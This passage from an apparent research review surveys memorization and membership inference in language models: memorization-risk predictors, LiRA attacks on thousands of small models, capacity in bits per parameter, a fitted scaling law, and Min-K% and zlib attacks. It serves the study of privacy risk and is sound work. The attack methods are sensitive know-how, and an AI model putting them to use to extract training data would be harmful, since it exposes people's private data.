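Larger models memorized most of what smaller ones did, along with additional sequences. The 14B Qwen model memorized 93 to 95% of the sequences that the 0.5B model did. Given the shares above, the small model's memorized sequences would make up only about a quarter of the large model's on WildChat, a fifth on The Stack and a twentieth on FineWeb. An auditor who tested only the small model would wrongly flag few sequences as memorized by the large one, but would miss most of those it did memorize.

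Borkar and colleagues tried to do better with a predictor that scores a sequence's risk of being memorized from how well it compresses, how easily the base model predicts it, and how much one training step on it would change the model. They trained the predictor on the results of one fine-tuning run and tested whether it could identify the sequences that a model of another size memorized. The table gives the AUC of the risk scores for telling memorized sequences from the others.

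| Predictor trained on → tested on | FineWeb | The Stack | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B → 0.5B | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.877 |
| 0.5B → 14B | 0.965 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| 14B → 14B | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.809 |
| 14B → 0.5B | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.827 |

Predictors trained on the small model's memorized sequences did worse on the large model for two reasons. First, the 14B model's memorization was harder to predict, even for a predictor trained on that model. This accounts for the whole decline on The Stack and about half of it on WildChat. Second, the 14B model memorized types of sequence that the 0.5B model did not, so a predictor trained on the small model had no examples of them. The smaller number of examples did not cause the decline, since the large model's predictor worked almost as well when the researchers cut its memorized sequences down to the small model's number.

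Memorization was hardest to predict in chat data because the memorized sequences were less distinctive under the base model. After one training step, 21 to 26% of memorized sequences in WildChat showed an unusually small drop in loss, depending on the model, compared with only 1 to 10% in the code, mathematics, web and book data. The predictor in this test also had no information about duplicates. Keeping duplicates in the data and giving the predictor the number of copies raised the AUC for Qwen 1.5B on WildChat from 0.90 to 0.97, so duplicate counts might also improve predictions between model sizes.

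Similar attempts have had less success in pretraining. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tried to forecast a large model's memorization from smaller and partly trained models, but the forecasts were unreliable. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, still lists such forecasting as an open problem.

The predictor is already accurate enough to be useful for fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues removed the 10% of sequences with the highest risk scores and fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B again. Memorization fell from 3.72% to 1.87% on The Stack, from 4.87% to 2.90% on WildChat, and to almost nothing on the web, book and mathematics data. Removing a random 10% made little difference. According to the fitted power law, a model would have to be about five times smaller to halve memorization on code. The filtered models predicted new text from the same source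 nearly as well, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) at most 1.6% higher.

### Small datasets and rare secrets

Many organizations have far fewer than a million sequences to fine-tune on. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied datasets of 20 to about 3,300 examples, mostly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured memorization of the secret itself, such as a phone number or a diagnosis, rather than the whole document. They split each dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to a secret only one of them had seen. Patterns common to both halves should help both models equally, so a higher probability from the model that saw the secret is evidence of memorization.

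Most comparisons used the version of the model with the lowest loss on separate validation data, which is where a careful developer would normally stop training. Each secret was more exposed in a smaller dataset. In one test, a 160-million-parameter model learned the code numbers of fictional job applicants, which followed a rule too hard for it to work out. The AUC for separating its scores from those of the model that had not seen the secrets fell from 0.92 with 50 applicants to 0.66 with 2,198. The number of passes over the data explains little of this drop, because training stopped after about 24 passes on the smaller set and 16 on the larger.

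Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. Within 100 training steps, the longest passage the model reproduced reached 70 words with 256 examples but stayed under 20 with 1,024. This is weaker evidence for an effect of dataset size, because in the same number of steps the model sees each example in the smaller set four times as often.

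Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also varied how common a secret was within a larger dataset. Most of their 2,000 examples asked the model to copy an applicant's contact details from a file. In the remaining 1 to 10%, the answer was the applicant's "favorite number", a random four-digit number that was not in the file, so the model had to memorize it. As a control, they trained other models on the favorite-number examples alone.

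When secrets made up 1% of the mixture, or 20 examples, the models memorized the numbers much more strongly than when they trained on those 20 examples alone. At 5 to 10% there was little difference. The stopping rule explains this, because training ends when validation loss stops improving. Random numbers alone contain no general pattern to learn, so the loss stops improving after one pass. In the mixture, the model keeps getting better at copying contact details, so training continues for around ten passes, and the model sees the secrets again in each one. A developer who watches only the overall validation loss would not notice the memorization.

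The size of this effect is uncertain. In three runs of the 70-million-parameter model, training on the secrets made them 99, 2,459 and 8,671 times more probable than under the comparison model. The number of secrets also grew from 20 to 200 as their share rose, so part of the decline in memorization at higher shares comes from having more examples.

In related mixtures, which hid medical cases among other records, the effect appeared at 160 million parameters but not in Pythia-1B or Llama-3.1-8B. The larger models learned the main task within one or two passes over the data, so training stopped before they had seen the rare cases many times, which left the secrets in those cases less exposed.

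Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. With 20 medical cases, the average AUC rose from roughly 0.65 at 70 million parameters to about 0.9 at 410 million and above, though chance can produce an AUC close to 0.65 with so few cases. With 2,000 cases, the average AUC stayed low up to 410 million parameters and rose only at 1 billion and above.

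On student essays containing personal details, the effect of model size on memorization depended on the learning rate. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized the most when all sizes were trained at the same rate, but less than the 70-million-parameter model when its rate was ten times lower than the others'. Borkar and colleagues used one learning rate for every size of Qwen. Developers often lower the rate for larger models, so the exponents may overstate the growth they would see.

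## Membership inference on thousands of small models trained from scratch

Data extraction usually succeeds more often on larger models, after both pretraining and fine-tuning. Whether membership inference does too is harder to test, because the strongest attacks need many reference models and hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large language model more than once. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead trained over 4,000 small language models. The preprint was titled *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

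### The likelihood ratio attack in practice

Hayes and colleagues used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models that did and did not train on it. Training new reference models for every text would take far too much compute, so they used the same set for all texts. They collected twice as many texts as a model needed for training and trained each reference model on a random half. With 128 reference models, each text was in the training data of about 64.

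The bell curve for the first group's losses has mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and the curve for the second has $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The attacker divides the height of the first curve at the target's loss, $\ell$, by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\ \mu_{\text{out}},\ \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

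Suppose that the average loss on a blog post is 2.90 for models that trained on it and 3.00 for models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.92. That is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 1.6 from the second, so

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-0.4^2/2}}{e^{-1.6^2/2}} = e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$$

The loss is 3.3 times as likely if the post was in the training data as if it was not. If the probability of membership was 50% beforehand, it is now 77%.

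A legal disclaimer might have an average loss of 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other, with the same standard deviation. If the target's loss is 0.50, the ratio is only 1.02. An attacker who looked only for low loss would flag the disclaimer and pass over the blog post.

A ratio of 3.3 is still not enough for a cautious attacker. If all texts behaved like the blog post, about 5% of non-members would have a ratio at least that high. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the attacker would need a ratio of at least about 14, which means a loss of 2.88 or less. Only 37% of members would have a loss that low. For real texts, the two curves typically overlap much more than in this example.

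### The models and the strength of the attack

Hayes and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million (10M) to 1,018 million (1018M) parameters, on samples of C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The largest training sets had about 50 million texts, while earlier studies with strong attacks had used fewer than 100,000.

The reference models in these experiments used the target's training recipe and texts from the same source, and the experimenters set the threshold using texts they knew the target had not trained on. An outsider attacking a commercial model has none of these advantages, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what weaker attacks could achieve than to an estimate of everyday risk.

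The attack's success depends heavily on the number of reference models. Against a 140M model, the AUC was 0.594 when 4 reference models had trained on each text and another 4 had not. It was 0.678 with 64 of each, and going from 128 to 256 improved it by 0.2%. A researcher who saved money by using fewer reference models for larger targets could therefore make large models look safer than they are. Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by using 128 in total for nearly every attack.

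Results also depend on the attack. RMIA, which compares the target's result on a text with its results on many other texts, did better than LiRA with 4 reference models of each kind (RMIA's AUC was 0.643) but worse with 64 (0.658). LiRA's AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576 when it used the model's raw output scores (logits) instead of the loss.

### Two ways of scaling up

In the main experiment, Hayes and colleagues followed the compute-optimal rule of 20 training tokens per parameter and made one pass over the data. The 140M-parameter model, for example, trained on about 7 million texts, or 2.8 billion tokens.

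| Parameters | AUC | Change from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.592 | |
| 44M | 0.620 | +0.028 |
| 85M | 0.699 | +0.079 |
| 140M | 0.678 | −0.021 |
| 302M | 0.689 | +0.011 |
| 489M | 0.547 | −0.142 |
| 604M | 0.654 | +0.107 |
| 1018M | 0.553 | −0.101 |

As the models grew, the attack's AUC rose, levelled off, fell almost to the level of random guessing, recovered and fell again. It stayed below 0.7 at every size. The largest model was less vulnerable to the attack than the smallest, though it had a hundred times as many parameters. The researchers had expected the true positive rate to be about the same at every size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model.

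The 85M model had the highest AUC, but the share of members correctly identified at fixed false positive rates kept rising up to 302M. Both measures fell sharply at 489M.

The researchers then trained the same architectures on a fixed amount of data, about 8.3 million texts, again in one pass. This is close to the compute-optimal amount for the 140M model, but far above the optimum for the 10M model and far below it for the largest models. They ran the attack 16 times at each size with different random seeds. This time, the average share of members the attack caught rose steadily with model size at each false positive rate they plotted.

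The researchers ran another experiment to test the stability of the attack, and it also allows a precise comparison of two model sizes. They trained 125 models with 140M parameters and 127 with 302M on the same set of about 500,000 texts. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

| | 140M | 302M |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.706 ± 0.004 | 0.752 ± 0.007 |
| Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | 10.4% ± 0.5% | 18.1% ± 1.3% |
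| Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.0% ± 0.2% | 7.3% ± 0.9% |

When the training data stayed fixed, the two models' AUCs differed by only 0.046, but at the stricter false positive rate the attack identified more than twice as many training-set members for the larger model as for the smaller one. Under compute-optimal training, the AUCs for these two sizes differed by 0.011. The obvious explanation is that the larger model has more capacity per training text when the data stays fixed, and about the same when the data grows with the model.

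### Whether the zigzag is real

The ratio of capacity to data was the same at every point, so it could explain a flat line but not one that goes down, up and down again. Either something else about the models changed with size, or the measurements are unreliable.

Something other than size can shift the AUC by this much. After one epoch on the same amount of data, a 140M model had an AUC of 0.678 in the main experiment but 0.573 in a separate run that continued for ten epochs. Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap of 0.105 to variation between runs and to "substantially different learning rates". Of the seven steps between model sizes in the table of compute-optimal models, only the fall from 302M to 489M is clearly larger than this gap. The rise from 489M to 604M is larger by 0.002.

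The learning rate is probably the more important cause. Three attacks on 140M models with the standard recipe scored 0.675, 0.678 and 0.683, and the stability test found a standard deviation of 0.004 when only the seed changed. A change of seed would almost never produce a gap of 0.105. The gap also appeared on the smaller dataset of about 500,000 texts, where the attack on a 140M model scored 0.604 after the first of 20 epochs, compared with an average of 0.706 in the stability test.

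However, these comparisons may exaggerate how much the recipe matters for finished models. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over the whole run, so a model one epoch into a ten-epoch run is still changing a lot, while a model at the end of a one-epoch run has settled. If that happened here, the 0.573 was measured on an unfinished model and is weak evidence of how much two finished models of the same size would differ. When the researchers varied other parts of the recipe in complete one-epoch runs, such as the shape of the learning rate schedule, the AUC stayed between 0.660 and 0.676. They did not report a similar test that changed only the height of the learning rate.

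The main experiment is probably also noisier than the stability test, which kept the training set fixed and went no higher than 302M parameters. AUC varied considerably when Hayes and colleagues attacked eight compute-optimal targets of each size, trained on different samples of C4. With the training set fixed, larger models also gave more variable results. For one of the 16 targets at one size, the attack failed almost completely at low false positive rates despite a normal AUC, so anyone who had trained only that target might have concluded that the model was unusually safe.

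Neither of two simpler explanations, a bad training run or a peculiar architecture, seems to account for the low score at 489M. Training had no obvious problem, since the 489M and 1018M models reached a lower loss on new text than the smaller models did. The same set of architectures also produced a steady rise in score when the amount of data was fixed.

Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may have moved individual texts across the threshold, which matters most when the attack identifies very few members. They also note that 20 tokens per parameter is only one of several proposed rules, and that another might give a smoother curve. A more direct test would be to train several targets at each size on different data samples, and to repeat this at two or three learning rates. Varying the learning rate would be useful because in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues'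 fine-tuning results, it determined whether the larger or the smaller model memorized more.

Until someone does this, the order of the three largest models is weak evidence and doesn't justify choosing a 489M model over a 604M one for privacy. There is stronger evidence for the broader result that, when the data grew with the model, vulnerability did not rise steadily over a hundredfold range of sizes. The researchers expected vulnerability to stay flat, and even that would have contradicted the idea that a larger model is automatically easier to attack.

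### A second pass, and more or less data

The number of passes over the data had a larger effect than most changes in size. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44M model for one pass over its full compute-optimal dataset and another for two passes over half of that dataset, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second.

The second model had fewer texts and saw each of them twice. Its AUC after the first pass separates the effects of these two differences. By then it had seen half the texts once, and the AUC was 0.628, almost the same as for the full dataset. Nearly all of the increase came with the second pass.

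This large increase in AUC did not extend to the attack's most confident claims of membership. At very low false positive rates, the attack was somewhat less successful after the second pass than after the first. Whether the second pass appears to increase risk therefore depends on the metric an auditor uses.

The attack became much stronger when models trained on the same texts repeatedly. The AUC for the 140M model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs on 7 million texts. On about 500,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1.0 from the thirteenth onward. Few developers would pretrain a model this way, but several passes over a small dataset are normal in fine-tuning.

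The effect of dataset size was less regular. Hayes and colleagues trained 140M-parameter models for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range.

The smallest dataset was not the easiest to attack, even though each text made up a larger share of the training data. This is probably because the model had hardly begun to learn. At about 400 tokens each, 50,000 texts come to 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the compute-optimal amount. After one pass over so little text, the model has been adjusted only slightly and predicts everything badly, including the texts it was trained on.

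### Unstable decisions about single texts

An AUC is an average over millions of texts, but a person usually wants to know about a particular one. Hayes and colleagues used the stability test to check whether the attack would give the same answer about a text if the developer retrained the model. They trained the copies of each model on identical data, changing only the order of the texts, and used the same reference models for every copy.

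They measured the flip rate, which is the chance that attacks on two of these copies lead to opposite decisions about a text. If the attack calls the text a member for a share $\theta$ of the copies, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 2\,\theta\,(1-\theta)$$

The flip rate is 0 if the decision never changes and 0.5 if it goes each way half the time. It is 0.47 for a member like the blog post, which the attack would flag in 37% of copies at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers called a decision indistinguishable from a coin flip if the attack answered "member" for between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies of the 302M model. The number of heads in 127 flips of a fair coin would fall in that range about 95% of the time.

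At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the members that the attack correctly identified in a typical copy of the 302M model were coin flips by this standard. Including those coin flips, 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means that the attack flagged the text in roughly 28 to 72% of copies.

The larger model was easier to attack on average, but the decisions about its members were less stable. At a 1% false positive rate, the decision was a coin flip for 12.6% of the 302M model's members and 5.0% of the 140M model's. The researchers looked for a member of the 302M model to illustrate clear and consistent recognition at this rate, but found none, even after relaxing their standard for consistency.

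A "coin flip" here means that the attack, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, flags such a member about half the time, not that half of its accusations are wrong. It flags an average non-member one time in a thousand, so a flag is still strong evidence of membership. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack catches 7.3% of members and accuses 0.1% of non-members, so almost 99% of its accusations are right, and luck mainly affects which members it catches.

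Hayes and colleagues go further. They argue that when an attack correctly identifies a text as training data, but would often fail to do so if the developer retrained the model, it has not reliably inferred anything about that text. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a certain text is inherently exposed, but it matters less to an attacker who cares only about the one model that the developer released. For the person whose text it is, a negative result is weak reassurance, because the same attack might succeed on the next version of the model.

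Part of the instability probably comes from the order of the training data. In the compute-optimal 140M model, the attack was close to guessing on texts from much of the training run and did better on those from near the end. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that models forgot passages inserted early and retained those inserted late. A new seed changes where a text falls in the order, so one model can retain a text that another has mostly forgotten. Longer texts also tended to be easier to identify.

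Instability limits what a few texts can show about the effect of model size. If an auditor tests ten documents on a small and a large model and gets different answers, retraining either model at the same size might also have changed several answers. Averages over many texts are much steadier, except at the lowest false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the attack on the 302M model identified 0.9% of members, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

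### Members that the model can't reproduce

Membership inference and extraction both rely on some trace of the training data in the model. Hayes and colleagues used the compute-optimal 140M model to check whether the two attacks succeed on the same texts. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and computed the probability that it would write exactly the next 50.

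Of these texts, 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500, so the attack did much better than chance, but 29% of its most confident predictions of membership were wrong. The near-perfect accuracy in the stability test came from models trained on far less data than the compute-optimal amount.

Hardly any of the 1,000 texts were extractable. The easiest to extract, a member, had about a 0.67% chance of being generated on each attempt. An attacker would need around 340 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it, which is feasible, and the text would count as extracted under the 0.1% threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for books. But most of the texts, both members and non-members, had probabilities below about $10^{-44}$, too low for any feasible number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly LiRA flagged a text and how easily the model would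 produce it.

LiRA can identify a training text that extraction cannot recover, because LiRA looks for a small difference from the reference models, while extraction requires the whole continuation to be likely in absolute terms. Suppose that training on a text lowers its average loss from 3.0 to 2.9 per token. If the reference models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, the drop is five standard deviations, and LiRA will identify the text almost every time. The probability of a 50-token continuation rises about 150-fold, from $e^{-150}$ to $e^{-145}$, but the continuation is still far too unlikely to obtain by sampling.

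The test covered one small model trained for a single pass over its data, so it doesn't show how much the two attacks would overlap on a larger model. Carlini and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker could extract more of the texts from a model with billions of parameters, especially texts repeated many times in the training data.

Those heavily copied texts may be the ones that LiRA tends to miss. If a passage is on hundreds of web pages, a reference model that did not train on one copy will almost certainly have trained on others. Both groups of reference models then have a low loss on it, the two bell curves nearly coincide, and the ratio stays close to 1 even if the target model can reproduce the passage word for word. Hayes and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with and without duplicates and found AUCs of 0.683 and 0.680. But their deduplication removed only about 4%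 of the texts, too few to have much effect on an average over the whole dataset.

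## Model capacity against amount of training data

In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, larger models were easier targets for membership inference when the training data stayed fixed, but not when the data grew with the model. A possible explanation is that a model has limited room for particular texts, and that an attack's success depends on how much of this room each text gets. Morris and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the room in bits and to predict attack success from it. The version they presented at the ICML conference in 2026 is called *How much can language models memorize?*

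### Counting memorized bits

A language model can serve as a compression program. If it gives a text the probability $p$, a coder can store the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions mean shorter files. Some of the saving comes from knowing the language in general, which has nothing to do with any one text. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the target with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The unintended memorization of a text $x$ is the number of bits the target saves beyond what the reference saves:

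$$m(x) = \max\bigl(0,\ \log_2 p_{\text{target}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr)$$

A 400-token blog post might have an average loss of 3.00 nats per token under a model that never saw it and 2.90 under one that did. The total difference is 400 × 0.10 / ln 2, or about 58 bits, roughly enough to store 17 random decimal digits.

Estimates of how much a model has memorized depend on the reference model, since a poor one would make general knowledge look like memorization. Random strings avoid this problem because knowledge of language can't help compress them. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn at random with equal probability from a list of 2,048, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode. If a trained model encodes the string in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604.

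Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on increasingly large sets of random strings and added up the bits each model stored. The total rose with the size of the set and then levelled off, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and models of different depth and width gave similar values. Doubling the memory used for each parameter, from 16 bits (bfloat16) to 32 bits (float32), raised average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

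Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement by fine-tuning all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and needed 256,000 steps to reach 3.95, which is close to the float32 figure.

Other kinds of random data give lower values. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, had small transformers memorize one random label for each short input and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter therefore depends on both the model and the data.

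In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the proportional relationship. They trained small transformers on made-up facts of the form (subject, relation, object) and searched for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would mean that a slightly wider model can hold far more of them.

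But every subject and object had its own token. The embedding table, which holds one vector per token, therefore grew with the number of facts and contained 99% of the parameters in the largest test. The other 4,617 parameters can't have held all of the roughly 700,000 bits in those facts, since that would be about 150 bits each. Averaged over all parameters, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger sets, which looks a lot like a limit proportional to the number of parameters.

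Their objection to the training procedure is more serious. When the number of training steps is fixed, a model sees each string less often as the dataset grows, so the plateau may partly reflect too little training. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the error is modest for long runs, because by the end their measurement for full fine-tuning was rising by only 2 to 4% with each doubling of training time.

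Parameter count alone also does not determine capacity. Tan and colleagues mainly studied LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays frozen. These stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the model's feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and one on its attention layers stored 2.03. In another test, an adapter on an untrained base model stored 0.71 bits per parameter. Adding one trainable number that scaled the model's outputs raised this to 3.23.

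Coarser number formats can reduce capacity much more than the step from float32 to bfloat16 does. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters on invented biographies and compared each with a 16-bit model of the same size. Eight-bit models kept over 90% of the 16-bit capacity at three of the four sizes and 75% at the largest. Models whose main weights could take only three values kept 36% at 2.5 million parameters and 6% at 50 million. Much of that loss came from the learning rate schedule. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training made the capacity of the 50-million-parameter model 4.3 times as large.

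Morris and colleagues measured only GPT-style models. Basareh and colleagues also tested the newer OLMo-3 architecture, which memorized each set of facts at a smaller width than GPT-2 did, so the figure for other designs may well differ.

### A scaling law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues' models, when trained on ordinary text, memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. With still more text, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize, which should make it harder to detect whether a particular text was in the training data.

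To measure this, the researchers used the simple loss-threshold attack. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of accusations that are right and the share of members caught. When half the texts are members, flagging a random half gives an F1 of 0.5, and a perfect attack scores 1.0. They fitted this curve:

$$F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c_1\,\sigma\!\left(c_2\left(\frac{|D|}{C} + c_3\right)\right)\right)$$

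Here $|D|$ is the dataset size, $C$ is the model's capacity, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fitted constants are $c_1 = 1.34$, $c_2 = -0.034$ and $c_3 = -33.14$.

The paper has the fraction inverted, as $C/|D|$, which is probably a misprint. With these constants, the printed version gives an F1 of about 1.0 for an infinite dataset, but the paper gives the limit as 0.5.

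The units also need some reconstruction. The constants reproduce the paper's own predictions if $|D|$ is in bits, at 15.6 per token (the cost of a random choice from GPT-2's vocabulary), and $C$ is simply the number of parameters. If $q$ is the number of bits of capacity per training token, at 3.6 bits per parameter, the law becomes

$$F_1 \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 1.34\,\sigma\!\left(1.13 - \frac{1.91}{q}\right)\right)$$

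Morris and colleagues fitted the law's constants on small text models, from a collection whose smallest has 500,000 parameters, and tested the law on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion. They chose dataset sizes for which the law predicted F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. If those sizes are numbers of 64-token sequences, as they appear to be, the models had about 0.51, 1.1 and 4.6 bits of capacity per token, respectively.

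The paper describes the predictions as accurate to within 1.5 percentage points, but the largest error in its table is 9.3 points, where the law predicted 0.75 and the attack scored 0.657. Even with an error of that size, the law predicted the overall trend correctly. As the amount of data fell to about a ninth of what it had been, the attack went from slightly better than guessing to nearly always right.

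### Bits of capacity per training token

The law makes different predictions for the two ways of scaling up that Hayes and colleagues tried, and for a model trained on as much text as Llama-3-8b:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Bits of capacity per token | Predicted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, compute-optimal | 20 × parameters | 20 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10M | 3.4 billion | 340 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
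| 302M | 3.4 billion | 11 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 489M | 3.4 billion | 7.0 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1018M | 3.4 billion | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

Under compute-optimal training, capacity and data grow in proportion. With 3.6 bits of capacity and 20 training tokens per parameter, the model has 0.18 bits per token at every size, so the law predicts that attack success stays the same as models grow. On a fixed dataset, capacity per token increases a hundredfold from the smallest model to the largest, and success should rise. For the 8B model, an average text of 400 tokens gets less than one bit of capacity, and its membership should be practically undetectable.

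The direction the law predicts agrees with Hayes and colleagues' results on fixed data, but they saw success rise steadily over the whole range, while the law puts nearly all of the increase above 300 million parameters. The agreement is worse for compute-optimal models. The law predicts that attacks do no better than guessing at every size, but the measured AUCs rose and fell between 0.547 and 0.699. F1 and AUC are different measures, but both are 0.5 for an attacker who guesses, so LiRA was clearly detecting something the law does not account for. These models have less capacity per token than any of the large models Morris and colleagues tested, so the law's prediction for them is an extrapolation.

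The attack is the most likely reason for the gap. A loss threshold is a weak method, and a curve fitted to its results describes only what that method can find. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compared a loss attack with a new attack, EZ-MIA, on one model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter on between 10,000 and 250,000 texts. EZ-MIA looks at the tokens the model gets wrong and compares how far fine-tuning moved their probabilities up and down. As the dataset grew, the AUC of the loss attack fell from 0.583 to 0.542, and that of EZ-MIA fell from 0.870 to 0.724.

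More data made both attacks weaker, as the capacity account predicts. Yet EZ-MIA did better against models trained on 250,000 texts than the loss attack did against models trained on 10,000, so the choice of attack mattered more than a 25-fold change in training data. A developer who used the law to decide how much text makes a model safe would be protected only against the weaker attack.

### Capacity that training leaves unused

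Researchers measured capacity in models that saw the same strings many times, but developers usually make about one pass over pretraining data. Basareh and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

Song and Ye measured how long it takes to fill a model. The number of passes grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity, $f$, that the data would occupy:

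$$\text{passes} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f}$$

Data that would fill a tenth of the model's capacity took about 37 passes to memorize, and data that would fill half of it took about 3,100. These results come from very small models with random labels, but they show how far a single pass can leave a model from its capacity limit. A given dataset would fill a smaller fraction $f$ of a larger model's capacity, which fits the common observation that larger models memorize faster.

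When training is very short, the law can therefore greatly overestimate detection. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140M-parameter model on only 50,000 texts, which gave it about 25 bits of capacity per token. The law predicts nearly perfect detection at that ratio, but the measured AUC was below 0.7.

A larger model can memorize less than a smaller one if it gets too little training. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports such a case for models that write out graphs as sequences of tokens. The large model had 3.4 times as many parameters as the small one but a lower memorization score (0.20 compared with 0.32), which the paper attributes to too few training updates. In a separate test with a different way of writing out the graphs, models of three sizes each trained for 20 epochs, and memorization rose with size.

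The training objective also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Tan and colleagues planted two-digit secrets in the answers of some training records and trained the same kind of adapter in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the given answers, the adapter stored 92% of the secret bits. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own attempts, it stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so was almost never rewarded for one.

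### Average texts and exceptional ones

The law concerns the average text, but models use more of their capacity on some texts than on others. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8B model can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is enough for over 800 million random ten-digit phone numbers, at about 33 bits each. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, this capacity averages close to zero bits per token, but the model could still store a few million particular items in full.

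Morris and colleagues found that the most memorized texts contained words that are rare in the rest of the training data, such as a passage of Japanese in a mostly English collection. General knowledge of the language does little to help the model predict such a passage, so storing it can save many bits.

Repetition has a similar effect for a different reason. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk to a text depends on how often it occurs relative to the size of the dataset. If the number of copies of a password grows as fast as the dataset, the extra data does little to protect it. This is why the models trained on the Pile could reproduce email addresses from Enron that occurred dozens of times, even though the models' average capacity per token was very low.

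## Membership tests on released models from 160 million to 70 billion parameters

LiRA takes too much compute for most researchers to use on models with billions of parameters, so tests on released models mostly rely on attacks that need less. These attacks cover a much wider range of model sizes, but they are worse at detecting members, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the non-members.

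### Attacks that use only existing models

The loss attack is the simplest of these. Several others use the same token probabilities but are meant to correct for how easy a text is to predict.

The zlib attack divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A page that repeats one sentence forty times has a low loss under any model, but it also compresses to a very small size, so the division offsets much of the low loss.

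Min-K% ignores the easy tokens. It takes the set $S$ of the K% of tokens that the model found least likely and averages the loss over those alone:

$$\text{Min-K}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With K = 20, Min-K% scores a 200-token article on its 40 least likely tokens, most of them probably names, numbers and unusual words. The test is based on the idea that an unseen text is more likely than a training text to contain a few tokens with extremely low probabilities. A later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts for how the model spreads its probability over the other possible tokens at each position.

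The reference attack subtracts another model's loss on the text from the target model's loss. If the target's loss is much lower, the text is probably not just easy to predict. The ideal reference model has similar general ability but has never seen the text. Such a model is hard to find for pretrained targets because independently collected web datasets overlap. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly. For a fine-tuned target, the obvious choice is the base model it was fine-tuned from.

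### Pythia from 160 million to 12 billion parameters

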